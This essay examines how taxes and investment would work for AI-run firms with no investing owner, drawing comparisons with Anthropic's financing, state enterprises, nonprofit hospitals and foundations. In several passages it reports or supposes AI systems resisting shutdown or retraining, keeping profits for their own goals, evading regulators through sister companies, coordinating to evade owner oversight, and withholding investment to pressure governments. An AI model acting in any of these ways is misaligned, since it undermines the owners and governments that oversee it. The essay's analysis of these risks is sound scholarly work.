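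Owning a company normally includes a right to its profits, so an A-corp formally has investing owners. But Arbel and colleagues also expect AIs to use A-corps to hold the money and computing power they need for their own goals, and think those goals will often differ from what the humans wanted. An AI manager with such goals would prefer to keep the profits in the firm.

Shareholders have long had the same trouble with human executives, and they deal with it partly through their power to have executives removed. The owner of an A-corp would need a similar power to take back its certificate. An owner who could do this quickly could demand a payout whenever taxes were about to rise, and the A-corp would withhold investment just as the battery factory did under its shareholder. If the owner couldn't take the certificate back, or didn't dare to because nobody else could run the business, the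 A-corp would invest much like an ownerless firm, and the owner would never receive the profits they had a right to.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also suggested that they might move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would prevent more wrongdoing than they caused, partly because a fine would take away resources that the AI wanted. They also argue that governments could still regulate firms that moved, by imposing rules at chokepoints such as access to American markets and computing power. This would probably work better for enforcing liability than for keeping investment in the country, because a company that has to register in order to sell batteries to Americans can still build its next factory in Mexico.

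### Companies that nobody owns

People imagined companies without owners well before AI could run a shop. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes the end goal of some enthusiasts as "intelligent corporations controlled by nobody but themselves". Its example was the DAO, an investment fund with no leader. But the fund's members voted on where the money went, so people still made the investment decisions.

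The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may already allow a company with no members. A founder would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides, and then resign as the only member. *Human Indignity* (2018) mentions Bayern's idea in a discussion of loopholes that might give AI legal personhood without a new law or a court ruling.

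A company like this is closest to the ownerless firm in the earlier calculations. Nobody has a right to the profits, and nobody outside can withdraw money or replace the software unless the founder's agreement provides for it. The software might be able to admit a new member in exchange for cash, which would make it an ordinary company with an investing owner again.

The main doubt about Bayern's idea is whether the company would survive its founder's resignation. Statutes commonly close a limited liability company that has had no members for a certain period, so the company could continue without members past that point only if the founder's agreement can override the rule. Delaware's draft would forbid this override for its own AI companies.

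In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call a company run only by machines a "machine corporation", or M-corp. Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In their scenario, which Markovic summarises, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges all at once, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and sets up new companies to hold them. Someone at a human-run competitor that broke the same rules might go to prison, but an M-corp risks a fine or dissolution at worst, so it could break any rule when doing so was worth more than the fine.

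The name M-corp specifies who runs a company but not who receives its profits. A person hidden behind thousands of company names might be collecting them, and would be an investing owner who was very hard to find. Alternatively, the companies might own one another. Each would have an owner with a legal right to its profits, but nobody outside the group could take anything out, so the group as a whole would be one large firm with no owner.

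How much this group could escape depends on what it owns. It can transfer cash and software to a sister company in minutes, but transferring a battery factory changes only its legal owner. The government would keep the factory's output and jobs but might lose the tax on its profits, much as it does when multinationals shift profits on paper. It could respond by taxing things that can't move, such as the land or the electricity the factory uses.

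Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, are less worried about AI-run companies because a state creates companies and can dissolve them, a power they regard as an existing off-switch. Self-copying M-corps would make that power less effective, since closing one company achieves little if its assets have already gone to another. Even dissolving a company successfully wouldn't give the government what it needs from the factory, because someone would still have to run the machines and decide whether to build more.

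Hoel and Aguirre think an identifiable person should really control each company and answer for its actions. This person could replace the AI but wouldn't need any right to the profits, so the rule wouldn't bring back the investing owner. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill the role in name only, or how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed in another.

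At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but an M-corp would legally be an ordinary company run by software. Existing law may do more to hold the people around it responsible. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that it caused the harm on its own. Markovic also points out that others in the debate disagree with Hoel and Aguirre and think AIs should have more rights.

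### AI systems that own property

No AI system was a legal person as of November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the most capable systems should have some of the rights companies have, including the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Their reason is human safety rather than the welfare of AIs.

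Under current law, an AI company owns its AI systems and has good reason to switch off or retrain one whose goals differ from its own. An AI that can plan would foresee this and try to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Humans could promise not to switch the AI off, but the AI would have little reason to expect them to keep the promise as AI became more powerful. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is a better basis for peace. If courts enforced its contracts, an AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each deal would leave both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of many more would make fighting a poor choice. The writer Guive Assadi also favours property rights for AIs, arguing that AIs with property would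 have a stake in a system that protects everyone's.

If an AI owned the battery factory, it would receive the profits and decide what to do with them, and nobody could replace it as owner without taking its property away. It would be an investing owner that isn't human, but it wouldn't necessarily hold back investment when taxes rose, as a human shareholder might.

An AI that owned a firm would react to taxes as a human owner does only if it wanted to spend money on something outside the firm. An AI that cared only about the factory's growth would invest everything, as the managers of the ownerless firm do. If it also wanted computing power for its own projects, an announced rise in the tax on uninvested profits would give it the same reason a human owner has to take money out before the rise took effect. Even then, it might not react to every tax. The AI in Korinek and Lockwood's model spends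 money on its own goals, but it spends the same share of output whatever the tax rate.

An AI might be content to leave its money invested for much longer than people, who retire and die. This patience would make it less sensitive to the announced rise but more sensitive to lasting differences between countries. If the rise were from 20 to 40 percent, an owner who waited fifty years would still earn 9.4 percent a year instead of 10. A patient AI would hardly respond to a rise that made a human owner with a ten-year horizon stop investing. If capital grows by 8 percent a year abroad and 6 percent at home, the money abroad is about 10 percent ahead after five years and about two and a half times as large after fifty.

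A patient owner could also afford to withhold investment to press for a lower tax. With $100 of capital and a 40 percent tax on all profits, it has $6 a year to invest. Leaving one year's $6 idle for a year costs it $0.36 in lost profit after tax. If this led the government to return to a 20 percent tax, the owner would gain at least $2 in every later year. No small investor can achieve this alone, and a capital strike by human investors is difficult to organise because each would rather keep investing while the others make the sacrifice. AI owners might find it easier. Zucca warns that a single defect could cause harm through many AI entities at once because they run on the same model. Owners that share a model might also respond to a tax in the same way, without discussing it.

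Unlike a human shareholder, an AI that moved its money abroad to avoid a tax would still own it only if the other country recognised AI property rights. The first country to grant such rights might therefore have investors who couldn't leave, unless they could hold foreign assets through a company such as an M-corp. Each further country that recognised AI owners would give them another place to invest, so the first would have to consider more carefully how its taxes compared.

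AI owners would also worry about keeping their rights at home, because a legislature that grants property rights to AIs can repeal them. If an AI saw a 5 percent chance each year of losing everything, a factory that earned 10 percent would have an expected return of only 4.5 percent. An AI that required 7 percent would not build it. To get the investment, a government would have to convince AI owners that their property was safe, which is close to what Block meant by business confidence. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs will each have too much to lose from a conflict. The same fear of losing the benefits of trade would constrain a government that wanted to tax AI owners heavily.

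Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not rule out a catastrophic conflict. Their argument also requires humans to have something that AIs would buy, and some commentators expect human labour to become worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can benefit both sides even if AIs are better at every task, because an AI might still hire people for some work to free its own time for something more valuable.

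Others object to AI rights on principle. Birhane (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, warns that claims for such rights could shield existing AI and robotics from legal accountability for harming people and the environment. Hoel and Aguirre expect AIs to use almost any rights they receive to argue for more, until humans lose control.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and others fear that giving AIs rights would make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon disagree, arguing that the law could recognise an AI as a person in the same way as a human and still permit it to be reversibly suspended with its state saved, just as the law already permits people to be quarantined. But if the AI owned the battery factory, somebody else would have to decide what to do with the profits and whether to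 build the second production line while it was suspended.

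## Investors, lenders and suppliers behind AI firms

Even without a shareholder, the battery factory could still need a bank, an AI developer and a power company. If the owners of those businesses refused to deal with it, the factory would produce less, and the government would again have to worry about investors. How much this matters depends on how far AI-run production relies on other people's money and equipment.

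### How much outside money AI developers need

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. In the third quarter it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on renting computing power at short notice, which costs far more than booking it years ahead.

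The company has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The payments stretch over roughly two decades, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). About $70 billion is due within a year, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

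Anthropic owes much of its cloud bill however little its models are used, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If a law reduced its sales, Anthropic would still owe most of that bill. It would then need more outside money just as investors had less reason to provide it.

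So far investors have been willing to fund AI firms. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and raised another $26 billion by selling shares to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's finances are much healthier than its losses imply. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by the time of its October filing and still had $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. The third-quarter operating loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

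At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the coming year's commitments. If every investor had refused it new money that day, it could probably have kept its existing models running for some time, but it would have had more trouble paying for the data centres planned for later years. Investors therefore mainly influence Anthropic's expansion, much like the battery shareholder choosing whether to support the second production line.

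### Money with conditions attached

In spring 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank would pay $7.5 billion at first and $22.5 billion by the end of the year, but could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by then. If OpenAI did not complete this conversion to a for-profit structure, SoftBank's investment would reportedly fall to $20 billion, according to Verdict.

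OpenAI restructured, so SoftBank did not have to carry out the threat. SoftBank announced in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* that it had paid the last $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025. The condition may have led OpenAI to restructure sooner, but OpenAI also had its own reason to do so, since The Information reported that restructuring would make it easier to sell shares to the public.

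Google attached a different kind of condition to its investment in Anthropic. In April 2026 it promised up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Nolan, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the published contracts let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets. In November Google bought about $10 billion more in shares, which reduced the further financing available under the agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

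SoftBank met reluctant lenders in 2026 when it tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. The first version of the loan stalled, and by July SoftBank had reopened talks by offering better terms, adding a corporate guarantee (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). In September it obtained an $11.9 billion loan from around 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026).

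SoftBank, Google and the banks made demands of companies and did not ask any government to change a policy, but their conditions could still affect governments. A legislature considering a law against OpenAI's conversion would have known that the law could cost OpenAI at least $10 billion of SoftBank's money. The clause SoftBank wrote for OpenAI would therefore also have worked as a threat to the legislature.

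Google's revenue targets for Anthropic could lead to conditional withholding even if no one at Google had a view on the law, because the withholding would result mostly from the contract. Suppose a government stopped banks from using AI to assess loans, and Anthropic lost enough business to miss a target. Google could then keep its money, and Anthropic would build less. If the government repealed the rule and sales recovered, Google might pay after all.

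### Up the supply chain of an ownerless factory

The ownerless battery factory keeps all its profits, so it might never sell shares. But it might borrow, and its lender would want the money back. Suppose it pays for half of the €100 million production line with its own cash and borrows the other €50 million at 7 percent. The line earns €10 million a year before interest and tax, and first-year interest is €3.5 million.

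Raising the profit tax from 25 to 35 percent made the shareholder cancel the line, but it would give the bank little reason to refuse the loan. The factory deducts the interest before it calculates its tax, so the line still earns almost three times the interest due. If the factory puts everything left after tax towards the loan, it clears the debt in the tenth year instead of the ninth.

A price cap on batteries would worry the bank much more than a higher profit tax. If the cap cut the line's earnings to €3 million a year, the line could not even cover the interest. The bank would also refuse to lend if it feared that the government might seize the factory. Lenders would therefore protect the ownerless factory from policies that threaten repayment, but the government could raise the profit tax quite far before they objected.

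The factory also needs suppliers, who have investors of their own. It might rent its AI managers from a company like Anthropic, which depends on other companies in turn. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes some of them:

- SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.
- A separate company bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that.
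- TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028.

An investor behind any of these companies could refuse to fund the next data centre. Suppliers can also stop existing production, which the battery shareholder could not do quickly. If a shareholder refuses to pay for a second production line, the first keeps running, but a factory that lost access to its AI managers might have to shut until it found others.

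It could probably find another supplier if one refused. Anthropic rents from several competing cloud companies, and the factory could choose among AI developers. A policy that lowered every supplier's return would be harder to get around, because each would have the same reason to cut back. Like the employers in Lindblom's account, they would not need to coordinate.

Taxes on the ownerless factory matter little to these suppliers. The factory pays for electricity and AI before it has any profit to tax, so a higher tax on battery makers' profits doesn't change the price suppliers receive. If the tax slowed the factory's growth, they would eventually sell less to it. Apart from that, a government could tax battery makers heavily and keep the suppliers' investors content by leaving the suppliers alone.

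It couldn't do this with a profit tax that applied to every company. Suppose a planned data centre offers the same return as the battery line, and its shareholder has the same alternative abroad. At a tax rate of 35 percent, the shareholder would refuse to build it. The ownerless factory would then not get the computing power it needs for its second line, so its expansion still depends on an investing owner.

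The factory could get around this by paying more for computing power. The data centre would again be worth building once it earned about 10.8 percent before tax instead of 10. An owner of the factory might reject the higher cost, but managers who reinvest everything could accept it as long as the second line still made money. The factory could also rent from a data centre abroad, since instructions to machines can cross a border in a fraction of a second, which would leave the government with the batteries but without the data centre.

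Electricity is harder to replace from abroad, especially in large amounts. A government that no longer had to please factory owners might therefore still have to please power station owners. This structural dependence would be much narrower, and the government could respond by building power stations itself, which would be easier than taking over every business that uses electricity.

Officials may struggle to tell whose investors they depend on. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, for example, but only Akamai's filings name the relationship. Officials can hold back from a policy only if they foresee the damage, and a tax on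 an obscure equipment supplier might harm a battery factory through business relationships that no ministry had traced.

Several of these suppliers are also investors. Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to cover the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. A supplier like this has more to lose by refusing to deal with its customer, so a modest tax rise might not make it stop. But if it lost confidence, Anthropic could lose equipment, credit and a buyer for its shares at the same time.

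### Owners who cannot direct the managers

A company's shareholders can have little say in what it builds. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic, worth about $308 billion at the offer price, but their shares carry no votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust can elect a majority of the board. Neither the special share nor the trust's shares carry any right to profits.

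Amazon and Google can decide whether to give Anthropic more money, but they can't order it to cancel a data centre or pay out its cash. People at Anthropic make those decisions today. If AI systems made them instead, the shareholders would have much the same power as they do now.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) predicts that this will become normal. The essay responds to the hope that people will stay in charge of an automated economy because they own it. It compares these owners with Europe's landowning aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

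Part of the explanation is that aristocrats owned farmland, while the new fortunes came from factories and railways. Aristocrats could have invested in these, but most of the growth went to new firms that outsiders couldn't easily identify or buy into. Many industrialists started with a small loan and built each new factory from the profits of the last. According to the essay, AI firms are likely to grow in a similar way, which would make them less dependent on new money from investors.

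Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists everything their land was worth as a factory site, because they knew what a field would yield in wheat but only the industrialists knew what a factory on it might earn. The essay argues that AI systems would similarly know more than their investors and keep some of the gains, which they could invest for themselves.

If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. According to the essay, existing owners probably capture less than half of new value. If their share halved each round, they would have less than 1 percent of it left after seven rounds. This calculation assumes that nothing flows back to the owners, although AI systems might have to buy land or electricity from them.

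The essay's final argument is that people could lose practical control of companies long before they lose legal ownership. Managers know the business and give it their full attention, while an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. Investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers could be harder to oversee, because they could be faster and better informed than human managers and might coordinate with each other.

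If this is right, owners could no longer tell AI managers to invest less when taxes rose. They could still try to withhold investment by selling their shares, but a sale only passes the shares to somebody else, and the company keeps the money it raised. Anthropic's shares changed hands many times in their first days on the market, and Zinner points out that those trades did not change how much Anthropic had raised.

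When investors sell their shares, the lower price can hurt a company that needs to raise money again. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic would have to issue about 120 million shares to raise $10 billion. If a tax announcement halved the price, it would have to issue about 240 million. Human founders might postpone a data centre to avoid giving up so much of the company. AI managers who didn't mind diluting existing shareholders might issue the extra shares, as long as somebody would buy them.

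Refusing to buy new shares is more effective because it keeps money from the company, but it works only while the company spends more than it earns. A company that could finance all its growth from retained earnings could ignore shareholders who had no power over its managers, much as an A-corp could ignore an owner who was unable to take back the certificate.

Passive lenders keep more power than passive shareholders because a loan has to be repaid. SoftBank's new loan lasts two years, after which the banks can lend their money elsewhere without replacing anyone at SoftBank. Some lenders agree to wait longer for their money. Under Broadcom's notes, interest of 9 percent a year is added to Anthropic's debt instead of being paid in cash, so $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.56 billion if they were outstanding for five years.

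Human investors would also lose influence if AI systems built up their own money, as the essay predicts they will. A company whose shareholders refused to fund a factory could turn to an AI investor. The government would have less reason to fear human investors refusing to invest, though it might have to consider what the AI investor wanted.

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once AI can replace human labour, factories and data centres will matter more relative to people, and those who already have power will become more entrenched. A government would then need workers less and capital more. This would increase its structural dependence on human owners if they still decided where the capital went. If AI managers decided instead, the government would need the capital just as much but would gain little by reassuring the owners.

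Much therefore depends on whether AI managers do what owners want. A LessWrong commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that the problem would disappear if people could build AI systems that reliably served them. Owners would no longer know less than their managers, because the managers would be working for them. In the historical comparison, this would be as if many industrialists had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocracy.

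Such loyal AI systems could make passive owners better at withholding investment. Few people today move their pension savings when a government announces a tax rise. An AI system managing those savings could compare after-tax returns in every country and redirect the next contribution the same day. Millions of small savers would then respond to the government's policies as quickly as professional currency traders do.

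## Earlier producers with no investing owner

People have long produced goods without private investors. Socialist governments ran whole economies that way, nonprofits run most American hospitals, charitable foundations own some of Denmark's largest companies, and workers run some firms themselves.

None of these earlier producers exactly matches the ownerless battery factory. A nonprofit hospital comes closest, because it has no shareholders and can't pay out its profits. State enterprises had an owner, the government itself. A foundation has a right to the profits of the company it owns, but nobody can take them for personal gain. The members of a worker-managed firm share its profits, but often only while they work there.

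### State enterprises

The Hungarian economist János Kornai began his explanation of why socialist economies were always short of goods with what happens when a firm loses money. A private company that keeps spending more than it earns goes bankrupt, but a Hungarian state enterprise could expect a subsidy, a tax exemption or a cheap loan from the state. Kornai called this expectation of rescue a soft budget constraint. The more confident managers are of a rescue, the less they care about prices and costs.

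Factory managers still wanted to invest after the state had replaced capitalist owners. Kornai observed that they asked for new plants and machines almost without limit, which he called investment hunger. A bigger enterprise gave its director more prestige and more influence at the ministry. It also made daily work easier, because a factory with unreliable suppliers could make its own parts. Private owners like to expand too, but they risk their own money, whereas the state would cover the loss if a manager's new plant turned out to be a mistake.

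Nobody inside the enterprises had much reason to turn down a project, so the ministries had to. Directors responded by understating project costs, because a ministry found it hard to abandon a half-built factory. Governments ended up with more building sites than they had cement and workers for, and at times had to stop approving new ones.

If a ministry of this kind owned the battery factory, the factory's director would ask for the €100 million production line whether it earned 10 percent or 1 percent, and might understate the cost as €70 million to get it approved. Raising the profit tax from 25 to 35 percent would make little difference, because the director would ask for the money back. Kornai and Ágnes Matits examined the accounts of Hungarian state enterprises and found that a firm's profit before taxes and subsidies was a poor guide to its profit afterwards, because the state took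 money from firms that did well and gave it to those that did badly.

These governments still needed output, but they made the main investment decisions themselves, so the second of the four steps in the classic argument no longer held. They struggled to hold investment down. Each new steelworks used labour and materials that could have gone into consumer goods, and people queued for the goods that were left. When the Polish government raised food prices in 1970 and again in 1980, workers went on strike.

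Governments also depended on managers for information. A director knew how much the factory could produce and had good reason to understate it, because beating one year's target usually meant a higher target the next. Ministries and enterprises therefore bargained over the plan. This gave managers power over the state, but they used it to get easier targets and more investment.

*János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* disputes the idea that weak incentives were the root cause of the problems, and puts more weight on what people can know when they make decisions without a market. If that's right, less of this history applies to an ownerless AI firm that buys lithium and sells batteries at market prices, since its managers could work out whether a project was worth its cost. If managers expecting a rescue matters more, market prices won't help much,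 because the managers of an AI-run factory that made most of a government's batteries would know that the government could hardly let it close.

### Nonprofit hospitals

American nonprofit hospitals can go bankrupt, so they show what happens when a producer has no owner and limited money. Many hold large financial investments and use the income to help cover operating costs. Gains or losses on those investments change how much cash a hospital has, but not how much a new scanner would earn.

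Manuel Adelino, Katharina Lewellen and Anant Sundaram used hospitals' unexpected stock market gains to separate the effect of cash from the effect of expected returns. The average hospital spent 10 cents of each unexpected dollar on additional investment, or 30 cents over two years, according to Tuck School of Business' *Handle With Care*. Hospitals that already funded every good project, and no others, would not have increased their investment after such gains. Much of the extra spending went on equipment such as scanners. The response was stronger at hospitals with more debt or smaller financial assets.

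In the earlier calculations, each dollar of tax reduced the ownerless firm's investment by a dollar. Hospitals adjust their investment much less because they can save part of a windfall or draw on reserves after a loss. If a tax affected hospitals the way a bad year on the stock market does, each dollar taken would reduce their investment by about 30 cents in the first two years. A permanent tax would probably reduce it more in the end, since reserves run out.

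In *Financial Condition and Product Quality*, Adelino, Lewellen and McCartney (2016) studied a much larger shock, the 2008 stock market crash, by following about 3,100 nonprofit hospitals from 2005 to 2011. The hospitals' buildings and equipment grew by 7.9 percent in 2007 but only 3.6 percent in 2009. After allowing for differences such as size and revenue growth, the researchers estimate that the growth rate fell by 4.8 percentage points, or 61 percent of its 2007 level.

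The hospitals kept growing, which fits the prediction that the growth of ownerless firms slows without stopping. But the crisis also affected them in other ways. Banks cut lending, and fewer than half of the bonds hospitals issued in 2007 had a fixed interest rate, so many hospitals suddenly paid more on their debts. Patients also lost their jobs and the health insurance that came with them.

To isolate the effect of investment losses, Adelino and colleagues compared hospitals whose investments did well in 2008 with those whose investments did badly. After the crisis, growth in buildings and equipment had fallen by 4.3 percentage points less in the third of hospitals with the best investment returns than in the third with the worst. Most of the difference came from buildings. Nearly all hospitals cut equipment purchases and pay growth, but those with good investment returns continued their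 building projects. Stopping a half-finished building is expensive, and hospitals seem to have done it only when they were very short of money.

Nonprofit hospitals invested less when cash ran short, although no shareholder required a return. For-profit hospitals also cut investment sharply after 2008, and Tuck School of Business reports that nonprofits' response to extra cash is no larger than researchers have found at shareholder-owned companies. Some apparent cases of investors withholding money may therefore be firms running out of it. A government could tell the two apart by seeing what restores investment. A hospital that has run out of cash will resume building if it receives a grant, whereas an investor who wants a better return could keep the grant.

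Other nonprofits reacted in much the same way. *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2017) reports that Harvard University's endowment lost 22 percent in four months, and that the university froze hiring and slowed construction. The paper also cites research on universities in general, which found that when an endowment lost the equivalent of 10 percent of the university's yearly budget, the number of tenure-track academics fell by about 3 percent that year and by about 6 percent the next.

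Dranove and colleagues studied what nonprofit hospitals gave up after the crash. They measured each hospital's investment loss relative to its yearly running costs, then compared hospitals with large and small losses using data from 2003 to 2011. The average hospital did not raise its prices or spend less on each patient. In the 15 states with usable figures, it also did not treat fewer people who couldn't pay.

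The hospitals dropped some unprofitable services. The study tracked trauma care, emergency psychiatry, and drug and alcohol treatment. At a hospital with an average loss, the share of these services offered fell by about two percentage points. Profitable services such as heart surgery showed no clear change, though the estimates are imprecise. Fewer than 10 percent of hospitals, mostly famous ones and the main teaching hospitals, appear to have raised their prices above the earlier trend. At the rate the hospitals were recovering, they would have needed nearly 35 years to make up their losses.

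An earlier version of the study, *How do Hospitals Respond to Negative Financial Shocks?* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2013), also looked at electronic systems for ordering drugs and tests. Compared with the pattern in earlier years, hospitals with unusually large losses were about a third less likely than the average hospital to adopt one in 2008. The result is only marginally significant, but it fits the view that hospitals put off investment when cash was short.

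A government that relied on firms like these would have something different to worry about from a cancelled battery line. Nonprofit hospitals get tax exemptions partly because they provide services that a profit-seeking company would avoid, and those were the services they cut first. There is also some evidence that nonprofits protect patients better. When hospitals lose some of their ability to borrow, deaths rise more at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofits, according to Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?*

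It's less clear whether ownerless hospitals respond to policies before they take effect. Around the time of the crash, several states tried to cut what they paid hospitals under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hospitals sued and stopped most of the cuts, which is an example of instrumental power. Dranove and colleagues got similar results for prices when they left out the states that had announced cuts, but this check doesn't show whether the announcements slowed investment.

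Other evidence suggests that hospital managers do look ahead. Adelino and colleagues think uncertainty before Obamacare, the 2010 health reform, may have helped keep investment low. Richards, Shi and Whaley (2025), in *Economic Shocks and Healthcare Capital Investments*, find that hospitals invest less in information technology during recessions and more when public insurance expands. They think this is partly because of perceived uncertainty, as well as the hospitals' finances.

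Unlike the managers in the earlier calculations, hospital managers can keep money in the bank instead of investing it. If they expect the state to pay them less next year, they may postpone a new wing to keep paying the nurses. An ownerless AI firm could have an anticipation effect for the same reason if its managers valued a reserve.

A government has fewer ways to encourage a nonprofit to invest than a for-profit firm. The 2017 American tax reform left for-profit hospitals with more cash relative to nonprofits, which were already exempt from most taxes. *Side Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017* (Liew and Murphy, 2024) finds that for-profit hospitals then invested more relative to nonprofits. The reform also let shareholders keep more of what a new project earned, so it's hard to know whether the hospitals were responding to the extra cash or the better return.

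### Foundation-owned companies

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body with no owners that controls a business. *Enterprise Foundations*, by Thomsen and Kavadis, counts Carlsberg, Ikea, Rolex and Robert Bosch among the companies that foundations ultimately own. The foundation can spend its dividends on research or charity, for instance, but nobody gets rich from them. The foundation is still an investing owner, because it has a right to the profits and can choose to reinvest them, but it has no personal profit motive.

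In theory, board members who don't gain from higher profits may supervise managers less closely, and a foundation-owned company that can't sell shares to the public may lack the money to grow, as *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) explains. But foundations can wait a long time for results, which could help companies that spend heavily on research or machinery.

Foundation-owned companies in Denmark have done better than the pessimistic theory implies. Thomsen (1996) found in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* that they performed slightly better than the rest of the country's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992. Later work found similar profitability but slower growth and less risk-taking. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) report in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often,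 borrow less and survive longer.

Foundation-owned companies grow slowly. They seem to be cautious, and they pay dividends, whereas the ownerless firm in the earlier calculations reinvested everything. An AI firm whose managers were equally cautious would also grow more slowly than those calculations suggest.

These studies don't measure how foundations respond to tax rises, but the foundations' patience gives some indication. Like the patient AI owner discussed earlier, a foundation would lose little each year from an announced rise in the tax on uninvested profits, so it would have little reason to hold back investment. Low debt also gives lenders less influence. A foundation could still prefer its company to build abroad if taxes there were permanently lower, unless its charter kept the business at home.

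Many of these companies also have outside shareholders. Carlsberg's shares trade on the Copenhagen stock exchange, while its foundation keeps control. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, discusses how capital markets help govern such companies, alongside foundation law and government supervision. Like Amazon and Google at Anthropic, the outside shareholders can refuse to buy new shares but can't give the managers orders. A foundation that fears losing control may avoid selling new shares, and then the outside shareholders' opinion of a tax rise hardly matters.

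Foundation ownership hasn't stopped businesspeople from speaking out on policy, either. Foundations ultimately own the Wallenberg family's businesses, and Thomsen and Kavadis include the Wallenberg group among their examples. Jacob Wallenberg, a member of the family, still warned Swedish voters that entrepreneurs might leave.

### Worker-managed firms

In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward published a model of worker-run firms, based on what Yugoslavia was then attempting. Ward assumed that the workers equally divide the revenue left after other costs, and that they choose the workforce size that earns each of them the most. Under these assumptions, a higher price for its product can make the firm produce less.

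Each member earns

(price × output − fixed costs) / number of workers

and the members gain from taking on another person only if that person adds more revenue than the average member takes home. Beyond a certain size, each new worker adds less output than the average worker produces. A higher price therefore increases average earnings by more than it increases what the last worker adds. That worker now costs the others money, so they would prefer a smaller firm.

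Suppose 100 workers run the battery factory and make 100,000 batteries a year. The batteries sell for €100 each, and fixed costs are €5 million, which leaves €50,000 for each worker. Output rises with the square root of the workforce, so four times as many workers make only twice as many batteries. Under these conditions, earnings per worker are highest with 100 workers.

If the price then rises to €125 and everyone stays, each worker earns €75,000. If 36 of them leave, the remaining 64 make 80,000 batteries and earn about €78,100 each. Those who stay earn the most by cutting the workforce by more than a third and output by a fifth. An ordinary factory with the same technology and a fixed wage of €50,000 would instead expand to about 156 workers and make 125,000 batteries.

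A tax could also have the odd effect of raising output. A fixed levy of €500,000 a year would lead the worker-managed factory to expand to 121 workers and make 110,000 batteries, because a larger workforce would reduce each member's share of the levy. A percentage tax on what remains after fixed costs would leave its size unchanged, because the number of workers that gives each member the most before tax also gives them the most after it. If real firms behaved this way, a government could raise output by imposing fixed levies.

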